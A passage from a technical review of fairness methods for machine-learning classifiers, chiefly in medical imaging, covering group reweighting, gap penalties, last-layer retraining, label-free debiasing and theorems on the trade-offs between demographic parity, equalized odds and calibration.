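The table averages results over the four datasets and over GroupDRO and resampling. Accuracy and gaps refer to the observed attribute, which was sex in the X-ray task.

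| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Observed attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Observed attribute, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The first two rows differ by less than the variation between training runs. Even so, grouping by the observed attribute lowered overall AUROC in most experiments. The best groups for training were therefore different from the groups that showed the gap. But a hospital seldom knows which shortcut its network uses, and may have no labels for it.

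### Penalties on the gap

Gap regularisation (GapReg) adds the difference between groups to the ordinary loss. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, write it as

average loss + λ · |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

This version aims for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the penalty calculates the difference between groups separately for each true label, then adds the two differences. Both versions need group labels during training but not at prediction time.

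A penalty on the gap between groups can fall because the better-off group gets worse (levelling down). If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, raising the first to 0.6 cuts the penalty from 0.4 to zero. GroupDRO minimises the largest group loss, which is still 0.6, so levelling down does not improve its objective.

GapReg uses scores instead of positive calls because training needs a gradient. A call changes only when a score crosses the decision threshold, so a tiny change in the network usually changes no calls and provides no information about how to improve it. Average scores change smoothly, but they can be a poor substitute for positive calls, as two hypothetical cases with a threshold of 0.5 show.

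| Scores in group 0 | Scores in group 1 | Gap in average score | Gap in positive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.49 | All 0.51 | 0.02 | 100 points |
| All 0.55 | All 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 points |

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the two gaps can differ by almost the maximum possible amount, and that no fixed rescaling of the score gap corrects this. It replaces each score s with

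1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 0.5)/τ))

which is a smooth version of the step from a negative to a positive call. With τ = 0.01, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.27 and 0.73, while 0.55 and 0.95 both become almost 1. A smaller τ brings the penalty closer to the real gap, but then only people very close to the threshold have any effect on training.

Some penalties compare groups by their average signed distance from the decision boundary, and a person's distance has no upper limit. Suppose that in one group nine people are at −1 and one is at +9, while in the other five are at −1 and five are at +1. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, but 10% of the first group and 50% of the second receive a positive prediction. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the penalty and the real gap the surrogate-fairness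 gap. They recommend using a bounded function of distance so that people far from the boundary cannot dominate the average.

A smoothed penalty still protects only the threshold chosen for training. The maximal cumulative ratio disparity (MCDP), from Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, covers every threshold t:

MCDP = max over t of |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|

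F₀(t) and F₁(t) are the shares of each group with scores at or below t, so MCDP is the demographic parity gap at the threshold where it is largest. A variant ignores gaps that occur only within a very narrow range of scores. To train with MCDP, Jin and colleagues smooth the two curves, find the score where they are furthest apart in each batch, and penalise the gap there. The amount of smoothing is again a compromise, as the steepest and gentlest of the four smoothing curves they tried gave worse results than the two in between.

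They compared several penalties on the Adult income data, with sex as the attribute.

| Training | Gap in average score | Largest gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.7 points | 36.6 points |
| GapReg | 7.8 points | 22.4 points |
| Fair Mixup | 3.9 points | 24.9 points |
| MCDP penalty | 6.6 points | 11.5 points |

Although Fair Mixup had the smallest gap in average score, at one threshold its positive prediction rates for men and women differed by about 25 percentage points. The MCDP penalty more than halved that difference but also lowered average precision. MCDP is the safer choice if users may later change the threshold, but it is designed only to achieve demographic parity.

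A fairness penalty can also reach zero in training while a gap remains for new people. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a standard fairness algorithm to a decision tree that fitted its training data perfectly. The two groups' true positive rates were equal on the training data but 8.8 points apart on the test data. Similarly, when a network classifies every training example correctly, there is no gap in the training data for an equalized-odds penalty to reduce. A demographic parity penalty avoids this problem when prevalence differs between groups, because even perfect predictions then have a parity gap.

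Fair Mixup (Chuang and Mroueh) tries to make small training gaps carry over to test data. It interpolates between data from the two groups and penalises every change in the average score along the path from one group to the other. A score that rises and then falls back along this path could satisfy GapReg, but Fair Mixup penalises both movements.

Small groups are also a problem because their measured gaps are partly due to chance. If a model detects 80% of cases in the long run, the rate measured on 20 ill patients will typically be off by about nine points, and a penalty on gaps treats that error as unfairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore weakens the penalty when the evidence for a gap is weak. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead concentrates the penalty on the group with the worst equalized-odds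 violation, across several attributes at once.

### Separate output layers for each group

If a disease looks different in two groups, a single decision rule may not suit either. Domain-independent training gives each group its own output layer on top of a shared encoder. The encoder is trained on all patients, so a small group needs only enough data to train its own output layer, preferably from both ill and healthy people.

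A hospital that records the attribute could use the output layer for each patient's group. In the version that Alloula and colleagues tested, the layer with the largest activation makes the prediction. This requires no group label, but a patient may receive a prediction from another group's layer. The method was as sensitive to the choice of groups as GroupDRO. It raised AUROC on the X-rays by 0.07 when the groups were defined by whether a pacemaker was present, but did harm when they were defined by sex.

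*Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate output layer for each group, but only during training. The method trains an encoder, freezes it and fits these layers. It then trains a single new output layer to imitate, for each patient, the layer for that patient's group. The finished network, called FairDi, does not need group labels. However, its single output layer can follow different rules for different groups only if the encoder's representation reveals the patient's group.

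Delaney and colleagues make this use of group information explicit. Their network has one output f(x) for the task and another, g(x), that estimates the probability of each group. It makes a positive call if

f(x) − t · g(x) ≥ 0

where t lists a threshold for each group. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.4 and a patient's score is 0.45. If the network gives a 90% probability to the second group, the combined threshold is 0.41 and the call is positive. If it gives 90% to the first group, the threshold is 0.49 and the call is negative. Both outputs are linear, so a developer can merge them into a single layer. Delaney and colleagues choose the thresholds on validation data, which avoids relying on a perfectly fitted training set. The hospital does not have to supply the attribute, but the decision still depends on the network's guess at it.

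### Last-layer retraining

In last-layer retraining, the developer takes an ordinary trained network, freezes the encoder, and trains a new last layer on a small dataset balanced across groups and labels. This assumes that the encoder has learned the useful features along with the shortcut, and that the old last layer merely relied too much on the shortcut. If the encoder never learned how a disease looks in a rare group, a new last layer cannot help.

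*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares a version called DFR with GroupDRO and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network, then a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. The figures are for blond hair in the celebrity photographs.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 43.4% |
| JTT | Validation data | 81.1% |
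| DFR | Validation data | 88.3% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation data | 88.9% |

DFR almost matched GroupDRO although it needed far fewer group labels and retrained only one layer. The plain-training result comes from a separate experiment, but that can't explain such a large difference. None of these methods needs the attribute at prediction time.

### Training without group labels

Many datasets do not record race or skin type at all. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, proposed a method for text that uses no group labels, even to choose its settings. A helper model receives the main model's representation of each text and predicts whether the main model will classify it correctly. The helper never learns what the task is. If it can still predict the outcome, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the main model is probably relying on something simple, such as a demographic shortcut. They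 multiply the loss for that text by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the helper gave to what actually happened. With γ = 2, a text with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with p = 0.5 gets 0.25.

BLIND was tested on classifying the sentiment of tweets, with race estimated as in Elazar and Goldberg's study, and on predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The gap in the table is a type of average difference in true positive rates between two groups. The last row uses the same weighting, but its helper predicts the person's group.

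| | Sentiment accuracy | Race gap | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.9% | 26.7 points | 86.4% | 13.6 points |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 24.0 points | 82.6% | 13.7 points |
| JTT | 76.7% | 19.4 points | 84.6% | 13.6 points |
| Helper with group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 points | 83.4% | 12.2 points |

BLIND narrowed the race gap slightly and left the gender gap unchanged, although it improved some other fairness measures on the biographies. Training with group labels narrowed the race gap much more than BLIND did.

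The reason may be what the helper detects. On the tweets, it correctly predicted 94% of the main model's successes but only 22% of its failures, so BLIND mostly discounted examples that the model already got right. Orgad and Belinkov found no difference in how much BLIND discounted each race or gender, although probes recovered less demographic information after training with it.

A helper model's predictions can match an attribute when that attribute is easy to learn and almost determines the label. *Bias In, Bias Out?* used images of digits in which colour matched the digit in at least 99% of training examples. A helper model trained for one pass through the data learned to predict colour instead of shape, and its predictions were close to the true colours. When colour matched the digit in 99.7% of training examples, debiasing with these predictions raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.4%.

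Links between demographics and disease are usually far weaker. In the earlier example with prevalences of 30% and 10%, the model makes 130 errors in group 1 and 110 in group 2. Giving these errors extra weight, as JTT does, would therefore emphasise a set of examples that is 54% group 1, close to the group's 50% share of the whole dataset.

Newer methods try to infer the groups from the images. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes one that reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% on the celebrity photographs, higher than GroupDRO's in the table above. But that dataset has a strong and well-known shortcut, which makes the relevant groups easier to find than in most medical data.

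In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. They clustered the images by appearance and applied existing fairness methods to the clusters instead of to demographic groups. Performance across demographic groups improved, even though the clusters matched sex, age and skin type only weakly. On one skin dataset the clusters matched disease more closely, with malignancy rates ranging from 0% to 66% between clusters.

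| Training | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
| FairDi with demographic groups | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.082 |
| FairDi with clusters | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.067 |

Using clusters instead of demographic groups narrowed the gap for five of the six methods tested and widened it for the sixth. The paper's proof that no demographic group can have a higher loss than the worst cluster assumes that every demographic group consists of whole clusters. In the experiments, however, each cluster contained both sexes and both age groups, so the women in a cluster could have a high loss even if the cluster's average loss was low. The improvement is therefore an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee, and all the test images came from the same three collections as the training images.

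## What has been proved about removing demographic information

Most debiasing methods are designed to achieve demographic parity or equalized odds, or to learn a representation that guarantees one of the two. Several theorems establish what follows if a method succeeds, however it works. Most depend on the difference in prevalence between the groups.

### From invariance to fairness

Suppose that a network applies the same last layer and the same decision threshold to everyone. Whether a patient receives a positive call then depends only on the representation Z. Let S be the set of representations that lead to a positive call. The share of group a that receives one is

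P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a)

Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group, so the right-hand side is the same for every group and demographic parity holds. The argument works for any set S, so it covers every threshold and every classifier later built on Z without using the group.

Class-conditional invariance needs the same argument among people with the same true label:

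P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a)

Class-conditional invariance makes the right-hand side equal across groups for both values of y, so the model satisfies equalized odds.

Demographic parity at one threshold does not imply invariance, as *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose half of one group scores 0.1 and the other half 0.6, while half of a second group scores 0.4 and the other half 0.9. Half of each group scores above 0.5, so demographic parity holds at that threshold, although every score reveals the person's group. A developer who needs parity only at one threshold therefore does not need to require invariance.

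McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, call the resulting loss the "cost of mistrust". An invariant representation limits what an untrusted organisation can do with the data, but it limits everyone else in the same way. A hospital that trains and uses its own classifier incurs this loss without needing the protection.

A representation that retains only a little information about group membership can still allow a large parity gap. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) derives a limit on this gap from the uncertainty about the group that remains once the representation is known. With two equally large groups, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the representation reduces this uncertainty by 0.1 bits, the formula still allows a gap of 37 percentage points. Such a gap is possible if every value of the representation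 supports a guess about the group that is right 68.4% of the time. A classifier that gave a positive result to everyone who seemed to belong to group 1 would then select 68.4% of group 1 and 31.6% of group 2.

The ratio between two groups' positive rates can also be large when the difference is small. If a screening programme for a rare disease calls back 2% of one group and 0.2% of the other, the parity gap is 1.8 percentage points, but one group is ten times as likely to be called back. McNamara and colleagues show that limiting the ratio requires a stricter condition, under which no representation identifies a group with near certainty.

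### The cost of demographic parity

Let π₁ and π₂ be the prevalences in two groups, and e₁ and e₂ the shares of each group that a model classifies wrongly. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any model with demographic parity satisfies

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

McNamara and colleagues derived the same bound in 2019. It holds because, within a group, only errors can make the share of positive calls differ from the prevalence. Each missed case lowers the share and each false alarm raises it, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same share of positive calls, q. Their error rates, e₁ and e₂, are therefore at least |π₁ − q| and |π₂ − q|, where π₁ and π₂ are the prevalences. For any q, these two differences add up to at least |π₁ − π₂|, so e₁ + e₂ is also at least |π₁ − π₂|.

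For the two groups of 1,000 patients each, with prevalences of 30% and 10%, a perfect test gives 300 positive calls in group 1 and 100 in group 2, which violates demographic parity. The table shows the fewest errors possible if both groups must have the same positive rate.

| Positive rate in both groups | Ill patients missed in group 1 | False alarms in group 2 | Sum of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
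| 10% | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 30% | 0 | 200 | 20% |

The sum always equals the difference in prevalence, but the positive rate the developer chooses determines which group the errors fall on. The perfect test also satisfied equalized odds, which no longer hold once parity is imposed. At a positive rate of 20%, the model finds 67% of the ill patients in group 1 and all of them in group 2. It gives false alarms to 11% of the healthy patients in group 2 and to none in group 1.

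The bound weights both groups equally, whereas ordinary training weights them by their number of patients. If group 2 supplied only 5% of the patients, predicting positive for 30% of each group would add one percentage point to the overall error rate, and predicting positive for 20% would add ten. Minimising the average error under a parity constraint would therefore place all the added error on the smaller group.

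Approximate parity relaxes the bound by the size of the parity gap:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| − parity gap

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. The error rates below follow from the sums and differences they report.

| Adversary strength | Parity gap | Errors, women | Errors, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 8.0% | 19.5% |
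| 1 | 11.3 points | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 9.5% | 20.1% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 12.4% | 23.6% |

Most of the narrowing added little error. At a strength of 5, the bound requires the two error rates to add up to at least 16.5%, and they already added up to 27.5% under plain training. The network was making enough errors for other reasons that parity could mostly change which people it misclassified. Increasing the strength from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and made predictions considerably worse for both sexes. The bound gives the minimum error that parity makes unavoidable, so it doesn't measure how much error a method adds.

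Zhao and Gordon also proved that invariance does limit the gap in overall error rates if nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups and the labels are almost fully predictable. The Adult data did not meet these conditions well, and the gap in error rates barely changed, from 11.5 to 11.2 points. In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, Zhao (2021) extended the lower bound to numerical predictions, such as the length of a hospital stay.

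All these results measure errors against the recorded labels, which may be wrong more often in one group. McNamara and colleagues note that demographic parity may suit data with biased past decisions, because it doesn't use those decisions as a standard. But parity does not ensure that the extra positive predictions go to the right people, as in Hardt and colleagues' lender example.

### Requiring both kinds of invariance

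A developer might try to avoid the choice by making a representation invariant both overall and within each class. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if prevalences differ, such a representation contains no information about the label. With class-conditional invariance, the distribution of Z in group a is a mixture of two distributions that all groups share:

P(Z | A = a) = πₐ · P(Z | Y = 1) + (1 − πₐ) · P(Z | Y = 0)

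Subtracting one group's distribution from the other's leaves

(π₁ − π₂) · [P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0)]

Marginal invariance makes this difference zero. If the prevalences differ, the bracketed term must be zero, so the representations have the same distribution for ill and healthy patients and no classifier can use them to tell ill from healthy.

An approximate version applies to ordinary yes-or-no predictions. In each group, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate can be no larger than

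(parity gap + larger error-rate gap) / (difference in prevalence)

where the larger error-rate gap is the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is greater. The model from the earlier example, with rates of 80% and 10% in both groups, lies exactly on this limit. Its parity gap is 14 points, its error-rate gaps are zero, and 0.14/0.20 is 0.70, the difference between 80% and 10%. One way to halve the parity gap without disturbing equalized odds is to clear a random half of all patients without looking at their scans. The model then finds 40% of ill patients instead of 80%.

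For three datasets about income and reoffending, Matsui Smola and Smola also calculated the most informative rules that satisfy equalized odds exactly. These rules use a separate, partly random threshold for each group. On all ten random splits of each dataset, the rule did as well as the best threshold in the harder-to-predict group and lost performance only in the easier-to-predict group. No rule based on the same scores could have satisfied equalized odds on these datasets without this levelling down.

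### The conflict with calibration

If a risk score is calibrated in a group, its average in that group equals the group's prevalence. Marginal invariance gives every group the same average score, so the score cannot be calibrated in two groups with different prevalences.

For class-conditional invariance, let m₁ be the average score of ill patients and m₀ the average score of healthy ones. Both are the same in every group. The average score in a group with prevalence π is then

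m₀ + π(m₁ − m₀)

Calibration requires this mean score to equal π in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every ill patient must have a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0, which only a perfect model can achieve. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* contains the general theorem and an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalences.

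In the two-group example, a positive call is right 77% of the time in group 1 and 47% in group 2. A class-conditionally invariant model has to give all patients with a positive call the same score, and the best single score is 67%, which understates the risk in group 1 and overstates it in group 2. A doctor who starts treatment above a risk of 60% would treat all these patients, although 53% of those in group 2 are healthy.

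*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) therefore rejects equal score distributions within each class as a standard for risk scores. It recommends calibration by group and equal AUROC, which a score can satisfy at the same time. The conflict also weakens if a tool only gives yes-or-no answers, because calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at a chosen threshold, as Parikh and colleagues note.

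### When prevalence changes

Prevalences may differ at a new hospital or after a change in diagnostic criteria. Suppose that inputs from people with the same group and true label still have the same distribution. Because the network is fixed, the distribution of Z among these people also stays the same, so class-conditional invariance and equalized odds still hold. Marginal invariance generally does not, because the proportions of ill and healthy patients in the overall distribution have changed.

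Suppose a developer balances the training data so that the prevalence is 20% in both groups, and the resulting model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each. The model classifies 24% of each balanced group as positive, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. If the real prevalences at the hospital are 30% and 10%, the model classifies 31% of the first group and 17% of the second as positive. It still satisfies equalized odds but no longer satisfies demographic parity.

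Parikh and colleagues confirmed this with models trained on data with equal prevalences. As they increased the difference in prevalence in the test data, the parity gap of the marginally invariant model grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap of the class-conditional model went from 0.05 to 0.03. They increased the difference by deleting positive examples from one group, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, as the theorem assumes. This assumption may not hold in real hospitals, and it did not hold for the American and Colombian skin images that Schrouff and colleagues compared.

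Class-conditional invariance can also hide clinically important differences. If doctors diagnose one group later, half of its ill patients might have severe disease, compared with a fifth in the other group. An invariant representation must have the same distribution among the ill patients of both groups. It therefore cannot put all the severe cases in one region and all the mild cases in another, because the severe region would contain half of one group's ill patients and a fifth of the other's. Some severe cases in the later-diagnosed group must share a representation with mild cases in the other group.

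### Tests on tabular data and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of invariance with plain training in 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 runs on Stanford chest X-rays. Their main method was fair normalizing flows, with one version for each kind of invariance. In some of the tabular experiments, they widened the difference in prevalence by deleting half or three-quarters of the positive examples from the group that had fewer.

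The table shows results after they deleted half, at the strongest setting of each method. On the Dutch census data, the task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation, which 20% of women and 62% of men had in the altered training data. On the X-rays, the tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs), present in 21% of women's and 31% of men's test images, and an enlarged heart, present in 9% of women's and 16% of men's. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score is from the actual rate.

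| Task and training | AUROC | Probe AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, plain | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, plain | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
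| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, plain | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Dutch results closely match the theory. Marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap, but it made error rates much less equal and predictions much less accurate. The equalized-odds gap was still 0.27 with the original prevalences of 33% and 62%, so the deleted examples do not explain these effects.

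Across the five tabular datasets, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized-odds gap on four. The effect on the gap depends on the threshold. On the Adult data, the gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40 at the threshold that Parikh and colleagues chose using validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, it fell from 0.39 to 0.06 because the model predicted few positives in any group.

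The calibration results also match the theory. If both sexes have the same average score, the calibration gap must equal the difference in prevalence. For edema, both were 0.10. The marginally invariant model overestimated women's risk by about seven percentage points on average and underestimated men's by about three.

Class-conditional invariance did better than marginal invariance in the paper's main results. It kept AUROC within 0.03 of plain training on every dataset and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on all but one, a crime dataset with only 400 test rows. But the run-by-run results for the same setting are less favourable. The equalized-odds gap is 0.41 to 0.48 on the Adult data, compared with 0.08 in the main results, and 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data, slightly worse than plain training. The main and run-by-run results agree for marginal invariance, so the evidence against it is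 firmer than the evidence for class-conditional invariance.

### Why removal helped on the X-rays

On the X-rays, marginal invariance narrowed the equalized-odds gap instead of widening it, and AUROC hardly fell. One reason is that prevalence differed between groups by 10 points for edema, compared with 42 points in the Dutch training data, so the bound implies fewer unavoidable errors.

The other reason is how far plain training had gone beyond the difference in prevalence. When a model satisfies equalized odds, its parity gap equals

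(difference in prevalence) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The class-conditional models give a rough idea of this amount because their error rates were nearly equal. Their parity gap was 0.27 on the Dutch data, close to the 0.30 from plain training. For edema, it was 0.05, about a third of the 0.15 from plain training. The X-ray network's positive rates for men and women thus differed by far more than prevalence alone would produce, perhaps because it used sex as a shortcut or because the diseases look different in men and women. Removing some of that excess brought the error rates closer together, but there was little excess to remove on the Dutch data.

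The results at different strengths of marginal removal fit this explanation.

| Strength | Edema, parity gap | Edema, equalized-odds gap | Heart, parity gap | Heart, equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| Low | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| Medium | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| High | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

Error rates were most similar at medium strength, when the parity gap was close to the amount that prevalence explains. Pushing the gap towards zero made the error rates less similar again.

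Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because their methods had not fully removed it. Their own adversarial experiments support this. Probes could still predict sex from the X-ray representations of networks trained with DANN, with an AUROC of about 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gap was only 0.03 for edema and 0.04 for an enlarged heart. The networks were far from invariant to sex, so invariance cannot have produced these small gaps. However, the gaps varied a lot between runs, and the researchers did not repeat the earlier studies, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

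"Partial removal" is also hard to measure with a probe. For edema, the probe's AUROC barely changed between medium strength (0.63) and high strength (0.62), but the equalized-odds gap more than doubled. A probe could predict sex almost perfectly from DANN's representation, yet DANN's equalized-odds gap was smaller than the gap at high strength. In these runs, the fairness gap did not consistently follow the probe score, even if other studies observe a link between them.

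A probe AUROC of 0.5 is also the wrong target when prevalence differs between groups, because even a representation containing only the correct diagnosis would help to predict the group. With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the diagnosis alone predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.60. In the Dutch training data, the label alone predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.71, about the level that the class-conditional model reached. An AUROC below this level requires discarding information about the label. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves more generally that removing demographic information cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data match the training data.

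Bringing the probe close to 0.5 worsened predictions on the X-rays too. Parikh and colleagues also ran 51 configurations of various methods once each on edema, using data with the original prevalences. Plain training had an AUROC of 0.84. One method brought the probe down to between 0.50 and 0.51, but its AUROC for edema fell to about 0.75. LEACE left the probe at 0.96. Models that added random noise to the representation passed a single test, but averaging repeated outputs for the same patient revealed the patient's sex again. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of such checks can rule out every remaining difference between groups.

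Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance unless the groups have nearly equal prevalences. They recommend reducing demographic encoding only to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions, but the theorems do not give that level in advance. As with adversary strength, a setting tuned at one hospital may not suit another, here because the difference in prevalence between groups may change.

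## Experiments in which the bias is put in on purpose

Jones and Glocker define the fairest model as the one that would predict best on data with no unfair link between group and label. Real datasets of that kind are rare, and a hospital that had one could train on it without needing a debiasing method. Researchers can imitate the situation by adding a known bias to the training part of an ordinary dataset, for example by blurring one group's scans or changing some of its labels, and leaving the test part alone. They can then compare the results with those of a network trained on the original data to measure how much harm the added bias did and how much of that harm a method undoes.

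This design has two weaknesses. The original data may already contain bias, which would make some of the "clean" test labels wrong. An added bias is also simpler than a real one. Experimenters can change labels at random, but doctors who overlook disease in one group probably miss mild cases more often than severe ones.

### Colour in place of a demographic group

An early comparison of this kind used colour in place of demographic groups. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) used 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. They converted 5% of the training images to greyscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five. The test set contained every image in both colour and greyscale, so a network that used whether an image was in colour as a clue to the object would make more errors.

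Plain training gave 89.0% accuracy on the colour test images, while a network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0% on the same images. Colour in the biased training set carried extra information about the objects, but the shortcut it provided lowered accuracy by more than that information raised it.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods. In a second version of the test, they replaced the greyscale images with pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection, ImageNet. They also tried the methods on photographs of celebrities, where attributes such as smiling are already linked to sex, and weighted those test results so that men and women counted equally for each attribute. The first two columns of results show accuracy and the last shows average precision.

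| Method | Colour and greyscale | Two collections | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.5% | 79.4% | 74.7% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| Adversary made uncertain | 83.8% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| Adversary with reversed gradient and projection | 84.1% | 73.1% | – |
| Separate output layers | 92.0% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

Adversarial training did worse than plain training every time. One reason is that features useful for recognising objects also reveal whether an image is in colour. Wang and colleagues trained a network on colour images alone, so that it had no shortcut to learn, and a linear probe on its features could still separate colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy. Removing that information therefore damages the features the network needs. The adversary also left some of the information in place, as probe accuracy fell from 99.0% to 78.2%, still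 well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Separate output layers worked best on both artificial tasks, but only when the network summed the two layers' outputs. Using only the layer for the image's own type gave 88.9% accuracy, because each layer had trained on only 250 images of some classes.

The ranking changed on the faces, where oversampling came first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large dataset, the similarity between the two groups' images, and a weaker link between attribute and sex (on average, 80% of the people with an attribute were of one sex). Oversampling had done worst relative to plain training when the groups came from different collections, because the network memorised the few images that were repeated. The best method therefore differed between added and natural bias, even within a single study.

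### Wrong labels in one group

Medical studies often simulate underdiagnosis by relabelling some ill patients in one group as healthy. The effect depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a network can tell from an image which group a patient belongs to. Suppose two groups are the same size, and patients with a certain kind of scan have a 60% chance of disease in both. The table shows the scores a perfectly trained network would give such a scan if a share of the ill patients in one group are labelled healthy in the training data.

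| Ill patients mislabelled | Groups separable? | Score, affected group | Score, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | Yes | 45% | 60% |
| 25% | No | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | No | 45% | 45% |

With a decision threshold of 50%, mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients makes the network miss cases only in the affected group, and only if the groups are separable. If they are not separable, the correct labels in the other group outweigh the wrong ones. If half of the ill patients are mislabelled and the groups are not separable, the network misses ill patients in both groups. Comparing the groups would then not reveal the bias, because there is no fairness gap between them.

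Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, using chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. For each combination, they mislabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group, then trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones. Where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, it fell mainly in the mislabelled group. The exception was sex in the Boston X-rays, where the other group also lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, each from fewer patients.

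Jones and colleagues also trained probes on the finished networks. In networks trained on the damaged labels, the representations contained more demographic information when the groups were more separable. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. A network thus seems to encode group membership more strongly when it helps predict the labels. Jones and colleagues expect that any underdiagnosis already present in the original labels had a smaller effect than the errors they added.

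Later work extends the result to other tasks. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) added wrong labels to a task on breast density in mammograms, where some of the groups were defined by the scanner's manufacturer. The network's representation shifted mainly for the group with the wrong labels. Error rates also depended on whether the decision threshold was set on validation data with clean or biased labels, and a hospital with a real labelling problem usually has only biased labels.

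*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that separability plays the same role when networks outline structures in an image instead of classifying it. In that study, making the groups' representations more alike did no better than plain training and could cause levelling down. The figures in the table may explain this. When half of the labels are wrong, hiding the group from the network changes scores of 30% and 60% to 45% for everyone, so patients in both groups fall below the threshold instead of only those in the affected group.

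### Why removal fails on same-source data

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* gives a general argument about when removing demographic information can help. Using the earlier division of an image into disease features, X_Z, and group features, X_A, it states two goals in terms of mutual information, where R is the representation from plain training and R′ is one from which a method has removed the sensitive attribute A:

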